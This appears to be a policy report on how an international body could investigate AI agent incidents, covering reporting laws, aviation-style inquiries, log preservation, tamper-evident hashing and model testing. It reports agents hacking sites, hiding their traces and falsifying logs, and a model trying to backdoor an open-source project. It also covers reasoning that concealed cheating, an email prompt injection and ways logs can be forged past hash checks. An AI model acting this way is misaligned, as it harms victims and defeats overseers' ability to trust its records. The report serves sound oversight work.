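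New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report after they determine that an incident has occurred. A duty to report does not by itself give a state the right to examine the model or search the company's logs. Illinois lawmakers have gone further on audits by proposing that an outside auditor regularly check whether a developer is following its own safety plan. Such audits could later help someone investigating an incident, because they would record which alarms existed and who was supposed to respond.

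### Who may pass the findings abroad

These laws would be of little use to an international body unless officials could share what they learned with it. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission and EU governments to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement, which a country such as Barbados could request. But the article's wording covers the regulatory authorities of other countries and does not mention international organisations, so the EU would probably need a separate agreement before it could send a developer's log to the body.

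California's officials may forward incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but not to foreign governments, which are not on the list. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, and the emergency services office will publish only an anonymised annual summary. New York and Illinois likewise wrote their rules for their own officials. No state could easily arrange to share reports abroad on its own, because the US Constitution bars states from making treaties and requires Congress to approve their agreements with foreign powers. In practice, a request from a foreign government such as Barbados would have to go through the federal government.

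The Commission's July rules include a procedure that could make sharing less risky. When a company faces a possible fine, its outside lawyers and technical experts may read the Commission's file without redactions. The company must name them in advance, and they may not be its employees or show it the documents. The international body could adapt this procedure by letting two or three named experts working for the Barbadian bank read the developer's log and report only what was relevant to the theft.

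### How several states investigate one air crash

Countries have shared the work of investigating air crashes for decades. The rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. The state where the crash happened leads the investigation. It can hand over all or part of the work to another state, as Ukraine did in 2014 when it passed the inquiry into Malaysia Airlines flight 17 to the Netherlands.

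Another state may appoint an accredited representative if the aircraft is registered there or if its airline, designer or manufacturer is based there. These representatives can bring advisers, who often come from the manufacturer or the airline. The representatives may visit the wreckage, see the evidence, suggest questions for witnesses, attend the reading of the flight recorders and comment on the draft report. They must give the lead state all relevant information they have, and they may not reveal its findings without its consent. A state whose citizens died can send an expert with narrower rights.

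The lead state should send out a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within 12 months if possible. If it misses that date, it should publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the crash. Many states miss the 12-month deadline. The airline association IATA counted 214 accidents between 2018 and 2022 and found final reports for only 96, 31 of them published within a year. A deadline with no penalty has evidently not been enough to get reports out on time, even in aviation, where most governments want to know what caused a crash.

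Annex 13 states that the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Courts and prosecutors work separately, and can obtain cockpit recordings and witness statements from the investigators only if a competent authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. The reasoning is that pilots will say less if they expect their words to be used at their own trials.

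The OpenAI staff who let a test continue after the alert of 27 June might also speak more candidly to an investigator who could not fine their employer. In the EU, the office that receives a company's incident reports can also start proceedings against it. This may discourage reporting, although no public evidence shows that it explains OpenAI's silence about RubyGems.

Complete separation would not suit every AI incident, because some are crimes. If a customer told the agent to rob the bank, the police would need the log too. Aviation investigators who suspect sabotage must tell the security authorities, who open their own inquiry, and AI investigators could likewise report suspected crimes. Facts about what the agent did should be available to everyone, including the bank's lawyers, but interviews with engineers should stay protected.

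The design is weakest when the lead state caused the crash. In January 2020 Iran's air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran denied it for three days, then led the investigation, as was its right under Annex 13. Specialists in France did not read the flight recorders until July. Ukraine and Canada rejected Iran's final report as inadequate. Accredited representatives can see the evidence the lead state produces, but they cannot take over the investigation.

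### ICAO's own inquiry into Ryanair flight 4978

ICAO does not normally conduct investigations itself. On 23 May 2021 air traffic controllers in Minsk told a Ryanair crew flying from Athens to Vilnius that there was a bomb on board. The aircraft landed in Minsk, where the Belarusian authorities arrested a dissident journalist, Raman Pratasevich, and his companion. Annex 13 did not apply because there had been no accident, and Belarus, where the event occurred, was the main suspect.

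Four days later ICAO's 36-state Council ordered a fact-finding investigation. It relied on Article 55 of the convention, which allows it, at a member state's request, to investigate any situation that may create avoidable obstacles to international air navigation. The article does not oblige anyone to cooperate. Belarus supplied some records but did not make the controller who had spoken to the crew available for interview, saying the controller had failed to return from leave.

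In its first report, published in January 2022, the team found that the bomb threat was deliberately false but could not identify who was behind it. The missing controller, who had left Belarus, later gave the investigators his account and recordings he had made. In an updated report in July 2022, the team concluded that senior Belarusian officials had orchestrated the diversion.

An AI body would benefit from a clause as broad as Article 55, because it lets an organisation open an inquiry without asking the suspect's permission. But ICAO still depended on the cooperation of the states and witnesses involved. Its inquiry took nearly 14 months to attribute the event, and succeeded because an insider fled the country with evidence.

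### Turning a treaty right into national law

In the treaty-access design, each state has to pass a law requiring companies to admit the inspectors, as under the IAEA's Additional Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The United States has shown how a country with strong protections for private property can admit international inspectors. Under its 1998 law on chemical inspections, the government notifies the company and asks for its consent. If the company refuses, officials apply to a judge for a warrant, and the inspectors enter under American legal authority. The company does not have to trust the inspectors, and the process preserves the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches.

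The same law shows how a state can take back part of what it has promised. It allows the president to refuse an inspection and forbids inspectors to send samples from American sites to laboratories abroad. A similar clause in an AI law could keep every log inside the country, so foreign experts would have to read the logs there or accept an American summary.

Writing such laws takes time. States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, and inspectors first visited American commercial plants in 2000. More than 20 years after the convention took effect, only about 120 of its 193 members had laws covering all its basic requirements.

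Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), by the legal scholar Jianyun Huang, proposes starting with a framework convention and adding protocols later, so that states' duties can grow as they come to agree. This fits the treaty-access design well. The first agreement might require states only to name a contact office and answer questions, and a protocol could later give inspectors access in states willing to accept it. However, the states that matter most might join the framework and never sign the protocol.

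Hausenloy and Dennis (2023), in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, advised the UN against technical regulation. They argued that safety expertise and computing power were concentrated in a few mostly American companies, and that the UN should build norms and consensus instead. They still seem right about where the expertise is, but explaining one incident takes far fewer people than regulating an industry. For example, three outsiders learned a great deal at OpenAI in six days.

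American politics may also be shifting a little. The EU has renewed its push for a global agreement since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A treaty would still need two-thirds of the Senate and a president willing to ratify it.

### One theft and three states

Suppose the developer in the Barbadian case is in California, the agent ran on rented servers in Ireland, and the stolen money left a bank in Bridgetown.

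Under the national-authority design, the body writes to Washington, Dublin and Brussels on the first day. Washington can only pass the request on, because no American regulator has a clear power to demand the log for this purpose. The developer sells its models in Europe, so the AI Office can question it if the office is satisfied that the theft points to a risk there. The Irish police can seize records from the data centre, but they would need a formal request for legal assistance from Barbados, which often takes months. Even if each authority does its job properly, nobody may put the evidence together.

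Under the aviation design, Barbados opens an investigation. The United States and Ireland appoint representatives, who bring engineers from the developer and the cloud company. Barbados could delegate the technical work to a better-equipped government or to the international body, and by day 30 it has to publish what is known, even if that is very little. The design gives a small state standing it would otherwise lack.

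But copying Annex 13 exactly would put a state in charge that doesn't control most of the evidence. The state leading a crash investigation usually has the wreckage in its territory, and other states need its permission to see it. Barbados would lead the investigation of the theft, but most of the useful evidence would be in California and Ireland. Annex 13 obliges other states to provide relevant information when the lead state asks, but it gives Barbados no way to make them comply.

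Barbados can trade the bank's records, which the developer needs to find out how its agent got in, which other weaknesses it tried and whether a customer has lied about it. A sensible rule would therefore let a state take part in an investigation only if it shared the evidence it controlled. A government that withheld the developer's log would lose access to the bank's records and the chance to comment on a report that might damage one of its largest companies.

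Under the treaty-access design, the body notifies the United States and Ireland at the same time. If both have passed the necessary laws, its inspectors could read the developer's log within a few days, with a judge's warrant if the company objects. If only Ireland has joined, the inspectors can examine the rented servers. These might show which commands the agent ran, but perhaps not who the customer was or what the developer's staff knew.

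| | National authority compels | One state leads, others take part | Body has treaty access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Could begin now, but each request waits for a regulator | A report due within 30 days, though evidence may come later | Days once the laws exist, probably years before that |
| Protection of secrets | Strongest, since raw evidence can stay with the regulator | Representatives see the evidence and must keep it confidential | Depends on managed access and on the body's own security |
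| Independence | Weak if the regulator wants to protect a national company | Better, because several states watch each other | Best, if staff do not answer to their home governments |
| Likely failure | The regulator is slow, or may not share what it finds | The state with the evidence sends a representative but no log | The home state never joins, or writes exceptions into its law |

The aviation design may be the easiest for Washington to accept, because American investigators and manufacturers already work under it and it leaves a state in charge. It would not meet every American objection, but "central control" describes air crash investigations poorly.

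### Agreements between the body and companies

A company can also agree by contract to give investigators access. In May 2026 the Commission welcomed OpenAI's offer of access to its GPT-5.5 model. Anthropic had not yet agreed to give access to its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). Regnier said the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began in August (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

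Access to Anthropic's Mythos model depended on the American government as well as the company. The government had tightly restricted the model's distribution outside the United States, and the EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of negotiation before it could test it, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*. An EU official told AFP that the same thing could happen again. A contract between the international body and a developer would have the same weakness, because a company can't promise access that its government forbids.

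Within that limit, a contract signed before any incident could achieve a good deal. OpenAI negotiated the terms of METR's visit after the attack, when it already knew which questions would be awkward. A standing agreement should let the body choose the questions and the period to investigate. It should also name the officer who answers requests, set a deadline for access, and let the company remove secrets, but not conclusions, from the report.

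Such a contract could be easier to enforce than a treaty. If the contract sent disputes to arbitration, the body could ask courts in about 170 countries, including the United States and China, to enforce the ruling under a 1958 UN convention. Judges might refuse on public policy grounds, and arbitration is far too slow to help during an ongoing incident. But a company that broke its promise of access would at least face legal consequences.

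Companies might sign to satisfy insurers or large customers, or to avoid stricter rules. Smaller and less careful developers have weaker reasons to sign. If a few large companies paid for the body's work, the body would also depend on their goodwill, as METR does. The money should come from governments or a fixed levy instead.

### Would enforcing existing law be quicker?

In cash.ch's report on the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of AI, Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on undisturbed. He says the EU and the United States could instead act now by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking. He expects that the threat of prison for executives, or of fines in the billions, would soon end the companies' irresponsible behaviour.

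He is right about the timing. Even on an optimistic schedule, a treaty would leave several years of incidents without inspectors, while the Commission has had strong powers since August. In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaigners and researchers ask the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, to impose fines and remove models from the market. They also want the EU to build its own capacity to verify what companies declare. Doing both would help an international body as much as it would help Europeans.

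Hacking laws are less promising than Spielkamp suggests. The main American statute generally applies to people who intentionally access a computer without permission. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face, and a prosecutor would have to show what particular employees knew. The case would depend on the same logs and internal messages that an investigator needs.

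Stricter enforcement would also leave some victims without answers. A fine paid in Brussels would give Barbados no information about its bank, and the Australian government can't use an Article 91 request to find out when OpenAI first knew about the Medicare portal. The open letter's signatories ask for both full enforcement and EU support for an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed. The quickest useful step may be a confidentiality arrangement under Article 78, which would let the Commission share the answers it already has with an affected state outside the EU.

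## Securing logs and other records

Everyone who holds records of the theft in Barbados deletes data on their own schedule, so some evidence may be gone before investigators can use their right to see it. Investigators need to know what each kind of record can prove so that they can save the most useful ones first.

### What each record can prove

| Record | What it could prove about the theft | Main limit |
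|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | What the customer asked for, and what the agent read and answered | An answer that reports success may be wrong |
| Tool calls | The commands the agent issued, such as a login or a transfer | The command in the log may not be the one that ran |
| Written reasoning | The plan the agent wrote before it acted | It may leave out what drove the behaviour |
| Network traffic | Which machines exchanged data, when and how much | Encryption usually hides the content |
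| Permissions and configuration | Which accounts, passwords and safeguards the agent had | It covers what the agent could do, not what it did |
| Model version | Which model was running, so that testers can use the same one | A public model name may cover several versions |
| Training and change records | Whether a recent update or a training method encouraged the behaviour | The link to a single act is hard to prove |
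| Staff messages | What employees knew of earlier signs, and what they decided | Some decisions happen in conversation |

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) identify the possible causes of an incident, then the records investigators would need to test each one. They borrow this approach from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, and sort causes into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data, standing instructions and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available to the agent. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act, a term the paper uses without claiming that the agent has a human-like mind.

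One theft could involve all three. An invoice might contain hidden instructions to empty an account, the scaffolding might fail to filter them out, and the agent might treat them as an order from its user.

Ezell and colleagues say that investigators need activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of the system's tools to test such an explanation. Users' prompts and outside web pages mostly help identify contextual causes, while change records mostly help identify system factors. The activity log helps with all three groups of causes because it contains the model's written reasoning, its actions and timestamps, so an investigator who can save only one thing on the first day should save that log.

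The company's first report would contain only part of this information. Ezell and colleagues propose that it include the exact model and system version, a redacted log, the tools involved, and settings such as the random seed, a number that fixes the computer's random choices. The developer would keep the rest for investigators who ask, including the complete inputs and outputs of every component, a list of changes for each model version, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it.

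The EchoLeak flaw of 2025 shows what public information can leave out. An email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but the public notices do not explain exactly why the assistant complied. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden text from a user's request, or it may have identified the text as malicious and complied anyway. These failures probably need different repairs, and investigators could determine which one occurred only from the assistant's logs, written reasoning and change records.

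The framework's three categories of information leave out staff messages and interviews, which any inquiry into OpenAI's missed warnings would need. METR's list of requirements does include interviews. According to The Decoder, it also includes searches of the training data to count how often similar incidents happened during training. Even complete records might not establish the cause, because incident analysis in AI safety is still at an early stage, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes.

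### From preservation order to working copy

Fifteen American state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended, asking it to preserve evidence. The letter, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) signed first, lists eleven categories of material, including material on the attack, notes that agents had left for later versions of themselves, and staff complaints about testing safeguards. It warns of spoliation sanctions, which are court penalties for destroying evidence. Three weeks after the letter, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena.

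An international body could cover as much as the letter does, but it would need a more precise instrument. The letter's request for "all materials relating in any way" to each topic leaves OpenAI to work out which automatic deletions to stop. The sanctions would apply only if someone sued. The letter also went only to OpenAI, although the agents had used other companies' services too.

For the theft in Barbados, the procedure could run as follows:

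1. Order everyone who may hold records to keep them. The order names the accounts, models and dates, and tells recipients to switch off automatic deletion and keep the encryption keys. It goes to the developer, the customer, the cloud provider and the bank within hours of a credible report.
2. Copy the records before anyone analyses them. One person from the company and one from outside each calculate a hash of the copy, a short code that changes if the data change. They also note any error in the computer's clock.
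3. Keep a chain of custody, a signed list of everyone who has held the copy, when they had it and what they did with it. Analysts work on duplicates, and the first copy stays sealed.
4. Compare the copy with records that the company does not control, such as the bank's list of logins.
5. Remove personal and commercial data that the inquiry does not need before passing the records to a wider group. If anyone disputes a removal, a neutral person can check it against the sealed copy.

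The note about the clock matters because investigators can't match a login to a command without reliable times. The transcripts that OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The team had to reconstruct those missing times, and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

The order should never delay stopping an agent that is still doing damage. Engineers should copy a machine's memory before shutting it down if they can. Otherwise, they should shut it down and record what was lost.

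Under the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, one member can already ask another to urgently preserve computer data for at least 60 days while the first prepares a formal request to see them. The United States is a member, but China is not. The convention serves criminal investigations, so it would help more if somebody suspected the customer of theft than if the agent had simply malfunctioned. An AI treaty could require members to preserve data on request after any incident that passes the body's screening test.

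### What disappears after 30 days

A preservation order cannot recover logs that a company has already deleted. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies, according to Ezell and colleagues. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers "zero data retention", under which the developer stores nothing unless the law requires it.

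European law will set a longer minimum for some systems. Under Article 19 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use these systems, as IAPP explains. But both requirements are among the duties for high-risk systems that have been postponed. An agent that reconciles a company's accounts would also probably not count as high-risk.

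Australia did not hear about the Medicare access for 84 days. By then, a log with a 30-day limit would have been gone for 54 days, whereas a six-month limit would have left about three months to request it.

Short retention periods harm some parts of an inquiry more than others. Billing data might still show which customer was using which model at the time of the theft, so attribution could still be possible. But the records of the instructions and the agent's actions would be gone, and they contain most of the evidence of the cause.

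Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for a default period that investigators can extend, and for longer when an agent helps with financial decisions or can spend money from a user's account. They would also restrict who qualifies for zero retention. Companies have reason to resist keeping logs because storage costs money and a court can demand any log they keep.

### Three chained log entries

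A log may have been changed before investigators saved it. Chained hashes can reveal such a change. Each entry has a code, called a hash, computed from the entry and the previous hash, so altering one entry changes its hash and every later one.

A reader can check a toy version by hand. The code starts at zero. To get the code for each entry, the previous code is multiplied by 31, the number in the entry is added, and the total is divided by 997. The remainder is the new code. For the second entry below, 311 × 31 + 9,000 = 18,641, which leaves a remainder of 695 when divided by 997.

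| Original entry | Code | Altered entry | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open account 311 | 311 | Open account 311 | 311 |
| Transfer $9,000 | 695 | Transfer $90 | 758 |
| Close account 311 | 919 | Close account 311 | 878 |

Suppose someone changes the transfer to $90 but leaves the codes alone. The second code will no longer fit its entry, and if they correct it to 758, the third will no longer fit. They can recalculate all the codes to make the log look consistent, but it will then end in 878 instead of 919, and only someone who wrote down 919 beforehand will notice.

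The toy rule is easy to cheat, because a transfer of $9,997 would also give 695. Real systems use methods such as SHA-256, and nobody has found two inputs that give the same SHA-256 code. The technique is well established. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping, and notes that Certificate Transparency, a public record of the certificates that identify websites, now uses a related method across the internet.

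The final code has to be kept outside the developer's control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a tamper-evident log run by the operator still requires trust in the operator. A developer could therefore send its latest code to the international body every hour. A year of hourly codes, at 32 bytes each, would take up about 280 kilobytes. After an incident, the developer would have to produce a log whose codes match those it had already sent, and any missing hour would be obvious.

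The codes would not reveal the log's contents unless an entry was easy to guess. An outsider could then hash each likely entry until one gave the same code. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and revealing that number only when disclosing the entry.

Investigators may need to check one log entry without seeing the others. To allow this, the developer can arrange the entries' hashes in a tree by combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. In a log of a million entries, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that a particular entry belonged to the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines such a tree with encryption, so that an operator can disclose single events and keep the rest private.

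Even when lodging works, the developer can still alter an entry before sending that hour's code. And if the developer destroys the log afterwards, the body can prove that a log existed but can't recover its contents.

### Why investigators need a second record

Hashes also cannot show that a log was complete or true when the software wrote it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on aider, a coding agent. Aider's log is written by its harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. The researchers made the harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and insert an invented sentence in 14 others. All 28 false logs passed the hash chain check.

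Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a short proof that a log and its hashes alone cannot reveal whether an agent left out an action. In one case, an agent performs two permitted actions and records both. In the other, it also performs a forbidden third action and doesn't record it. The log and its hashes are identical in both cases, so nobody can tell from them which one occurred.

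Logs can also be incomplete when no one intended to deceive. SWE-agent, another coding program, failed to record some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs that Dai and colleagues examined. When the model sent several calls in one reply, the program rejected the reply and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. The logs looked orderly, and the researchers found the gaps only because they had kept a second record outside the program.

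In tests, comparing logs with the outside record detected alterations far more reliably than careful reading did. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 logs and asked AI models and people to identify the altered logs. One AI model spotted 49% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered logs. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, spotted 37%. In a separate test, fixed rules that compared each log with the outside record caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs.

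The coding tasks took at most seven minutes, and the laboratory recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model. A real incident may last days and involve machines that nobody was recording. Still, the two results differ greatly, and none of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers audited keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

Existing records can sometimes fill the gap. The customer's harness, the developer's servers and the bank's servers would each have recorded part of the theft if the customer ran the agent through the developer's paid service. When a developer tests its own agents, as OpenAI did, it holds both the harness and server records, so the victim's logs become much more important.

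Zhao uses an invented firm to show how to draw conclusions from such a comparison. The firm says a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the records from the agent, the server that issues permissions and the mail gateway all match. For a second, the agent's chat window recorded a confirmation, but the server's complete log contains no approval, which is enough to disprove the firm's claim. For a third, the server's log was lost when the firm moved its data, so Zhao calls the result undecidable and treats the loss as a separate failing. The gateway also recorded a fourth email that is missing from the agent's log, and a person using the same account might have sent it.

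An AI body should adopt the third verdict and name the record that would have settled the matter. It should also expect reassuring claims to be harder to confirm than to refute. If a developer stated that its agent attacked only one bank, one login record from a second bank would disprove the statement. To confirm it, investigators would need an outside record that every such attack would have left.

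### Deleted, selected and unread records

Agents can remove evidence without their developer's knowledge. Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics firm, found that OpenAI's agents had collected data from 55 government and institutional websites. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, the agents used temporary email inboxes and private accounts on Urlquery, a service that scans websites for malware, then deleted the access records or made them inaccessible. The firm could not tell whether the agents were covering their tracks or working around the limits of a test. Preservation orders should therefore also go to the outside services an agent used, because they may have backups.

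A log that the agent can edit is poor evidence of what the agent did, as the falsified entries at OpenAI showed. The developer should write the log from a separate machine that the agent cannot access.

A company can mislead investigators, even by accident, by sending them a selection of genuine records. OpenAI assembled its first set of transcripts for Wijk and colleagues by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web addresses. Such a search mainly finds behaviour that its designers already suspect. The body should write the search terms itself, ask how many records the search excluded, and read a random sample of them.

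The outside team did something similar with the agents' message board. The complete copy held about 20 million files and folders. The team worked with the 1.2 million whose names began with "zz", which the agents usually used to mark a message. Working with an OpenAI researcher, the team then examined the rest and found no sign of intentional messages.

A model's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its behaviour, so investigators should treat it with particular care. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, who gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Ezell and colleagues also cite research from 2025 in which penalising a model for writing about cheating led it to hide the cheating. Investigators should ask whether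 the developer trained the model in this way. If it did, innocent-looking reasoning proves very little. A written plan to steal, followed by the theft, would still be strong evidence.

No team could read all of this by hand. A million tokens, the word fragments that models process, come to about 750,000 words, or roughly 50 hours of reading. Many of OpenAI's 1,300 transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even if each had only one million, one person would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

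AI analysts are fast enough but too trusting. Hjalmar Wijk called his team's AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The AI readers that Dai and colleagues tested overstated by 18 to 55 percentage points how much of their evidence was independently supported. It seems safer to match the records using fixed rules first, then have people read the mismatches and a random sample of the rest.

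### Privacy and trade secrets

Agent logs can contain medical questions, passwords and family photographs, and removing names does not make them harmless. OpenAI found 53 cases in which its agents had uploaded ChatGPT users' images to hosting services, where anyone with the link could open them. The company said it had already separated the images from the users' accounts and passed them through a privacy filter, according to the Romanian Mediafax report *Imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT au ajuns în afara platformei*. A body that collected logs from every developer would create another store of such material that could be stolen.

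Before an incident, the body would hold only hashes of the records. Afterwards, an authority in the home state could keep the sealed copy, so the body would not need to collect the records itself. Analysts could search the copy under the same limits as inspectors in a data centre. Zhao would restrict the second record to the fields needed for the check, and would limit who may read it and how long it is kept.

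Privacy is a strong objection to storing every user's conversations for years, but a much weaker one to preserving one customer's log after a theft. A reasonable compromise might be to delete ordinary conversations early but keep records of an agent's tool calls and permissions for longer. Investigators would then know, for example, that an agent had transferred money, though perhaps not what its user had told it to do.

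Protecting developers' secrets is a separate problem, since a competitor might use a model's written reasoning to train its own model. OpenAI let the outside team read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but allowed only 30 raw excerpts of reasoning in the published report, down from over 100 in the team's private report. The team paraphrased other passages and put the paraphrases in curly brackets to distinguish them from quotations.

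That arrangement protected the company while letting investigators see the evidence. A body whose staff included citizens of rival states would find it harder to negotiate, and those staff might have to read the logs on the company's premises and take away only notes. Outsiders also have to trust findings without seeing the evidence. Ezell and colleagues suggest releasing part of the data, and the body could also publish hashes of the records it relied on, so that a court with access to the originals could later confirm that nobody had replaced them.

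## Testing the model that was involved

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organisations. It said the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, a claim it based on the reasoning the models had written as they worked. Anthropic withdrew the claim in September, after its researchers had restarted Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved, from points in the log and changed the evidence it saw. Signs that the target was real made the model more likely to write that it might be real, but hardly changed how often it went ahead with the attack.

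The logs were genuine, but later tests undermined the explanation drawn from them. A log records one sequence of events, while establishing a cause usually requires knowing what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose the log of the theft in Barbados shows the agent using a password it had found. Investigators would need access to the model to find out whether it would do the same again, whether a clear prohibition would have stopped it, and whether the developer's repair works.

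### Five levels of access

| Access | What it can show about the theft | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether the model agrees to use a found password when a tester describes the situation | Little beyond what any customer sees |
| Queries with the original tools and instructions | Whether the agent takes the money again, and which instruction or tool makes the difference | The developer's software and standing instructions, possibly the customer's data |
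| Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) | Whether a suspected kind of training produces the behaviour, and how easily someone could have removed the safeguards | A possibly more dangerous version of the model, which somebody has to guard and delete |
| Internal activations (the numbers a model computes while processing a text) | Whether the model's processing fits the reasoning it wrote | Details of the design that could help a rival |
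| Full weights | All of the above, without relying on the developer's software | The whole model, permanently if anyone copies it |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the original case against relying on queries alone. A tester who can only send questions and read answers cannot study a system's parts separately. If the bank's agent now refuses to use the password, the tester cannot tell from the answer whether the refusal came from the model or from a new filter in front of it. Access to the internals also lets testers search for harmful behaviour more efficiently and look for the mechanism behind it. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see training data, code and the company's own test results.

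*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access is the necessary minimum. Queries provide evidence about the actual system, work regardless of its internal design, and carry less risk than deeper access. The two papers are easier to reconcile for an incident than for a general audit, because an investigator starts with one act under known conditions, while an auditor has to look for failures that nobody has seen yet. The investigator can probably answer most questions by querying the model with its original tools and instructions.

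Outside testers often get less than that. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that developers still decide what access to give and often allow only queries, though government testing institutes in the United States and Britain have had more. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that testers typically have only days and often cannot verify what a company tells them about a model. It proposes three access levels that pair deeper access to the model with more information about it. Investigators need both too, because the weights would be of limited use without the agent's instructions and settings on the day of the theft.

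Fine-tuning is useful when investigators suspect that training caused the incident. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face and ran eight of its production models in it, none of which attacked. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in how its work was scored attacked in 38% of runs. This suggests that such training raises the risk of a similar attack, but it doesn't show that the same training caused the behaviour of OpenAI's agents.

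Activations have been less informative so far. Anthropic used a tool that translates them into short, plain-language descriptions. Mythos 5 had called its surroundings simulated during 234 actions, and for 44 of these, the tool's descriptions indicated that the surroundings were real. But the descriptions can include made-up details, and Anthropic regards the result as inconclusive on its own.

### Confirming that it is the same model

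A developer might present the wrong model, by mistake or on purpose, and a company that has just had an incident will want to repair the model quickly. Anthropic's fourth incident, which it found only in August 2026, involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, a version saved partway through training. Tests on the version sold to customers would not show how the checkpoint behaved. A preservation order should therefore cover the exact model and the software around it. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but the model could still be tested later if somebody keeps the key.

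If the developer deposited a hash of the model's weights before the incident, inspectors can watch its engineers hash the weights file again, check that the hashes match, and load the model from that file. Without an earlier hash, inspectors can test the model against the log. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word (strictly, a word fragment) and picking one. Inspectors can feed the logged inputs to the model the developer provides and measure the probability it assigns to the logged words.

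Suppose an older version gives each of 100 recorded words a probability of 60%, and the current version gives each of them 50%. The older version is 1.2 times as likely to have produced any one of the words, and 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 80 million, times as likely to have produced all 100. Comparing probabilities is more reliable than rerunning the model and comparing its new text with the recorded one, because tiny rounding differences between chips can change one word and, as a result, the text that follows.

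The test can compare only versions that the developer has kept and is willing to run. A small repair to the model may leave most of the logged text as probable as before, so investigators should look closely at the words around the decision to use the password. If the developer forged the log with the model it now presents, the two will match perfectly, and the best protection against such a forgery is the bank's own records.

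### Rebuilding the conditions without a second incident

The test system needs the agent's original instructions, settings and tools, plus stand-ins for the bank's servers and any websites the agent visited. Recorded responses are enough only while the agent repeats its recorded steps. Once it sends a different command, the system needs a new response. Anthropic had another Claude model invent these responses, and warns that they cannot perfectly reproduce the original environment. A copy of the bank's servers would be better, if one exists.

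The agent may also attack someone outside the test. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times on simulated networks. AISI gave the agents open internet access and had the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. According to its *Incident Report*, published in August, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs.

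In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It spent 34 hours on the attempt and used a second account to vouch for its own work (The Hacker News, *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing*, 2026). The project's maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

AISI stopped the runs within an hour of its first security alert and paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that by 1 October it had tightened its internet controls and introduced live monitoring, and could resume most of its work. An international body would need tight internet controls and live monitoring before it replayed a theft, and it should keep the replay offline unless the question being investigated requires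 internet access.

### Changing one thing at a time

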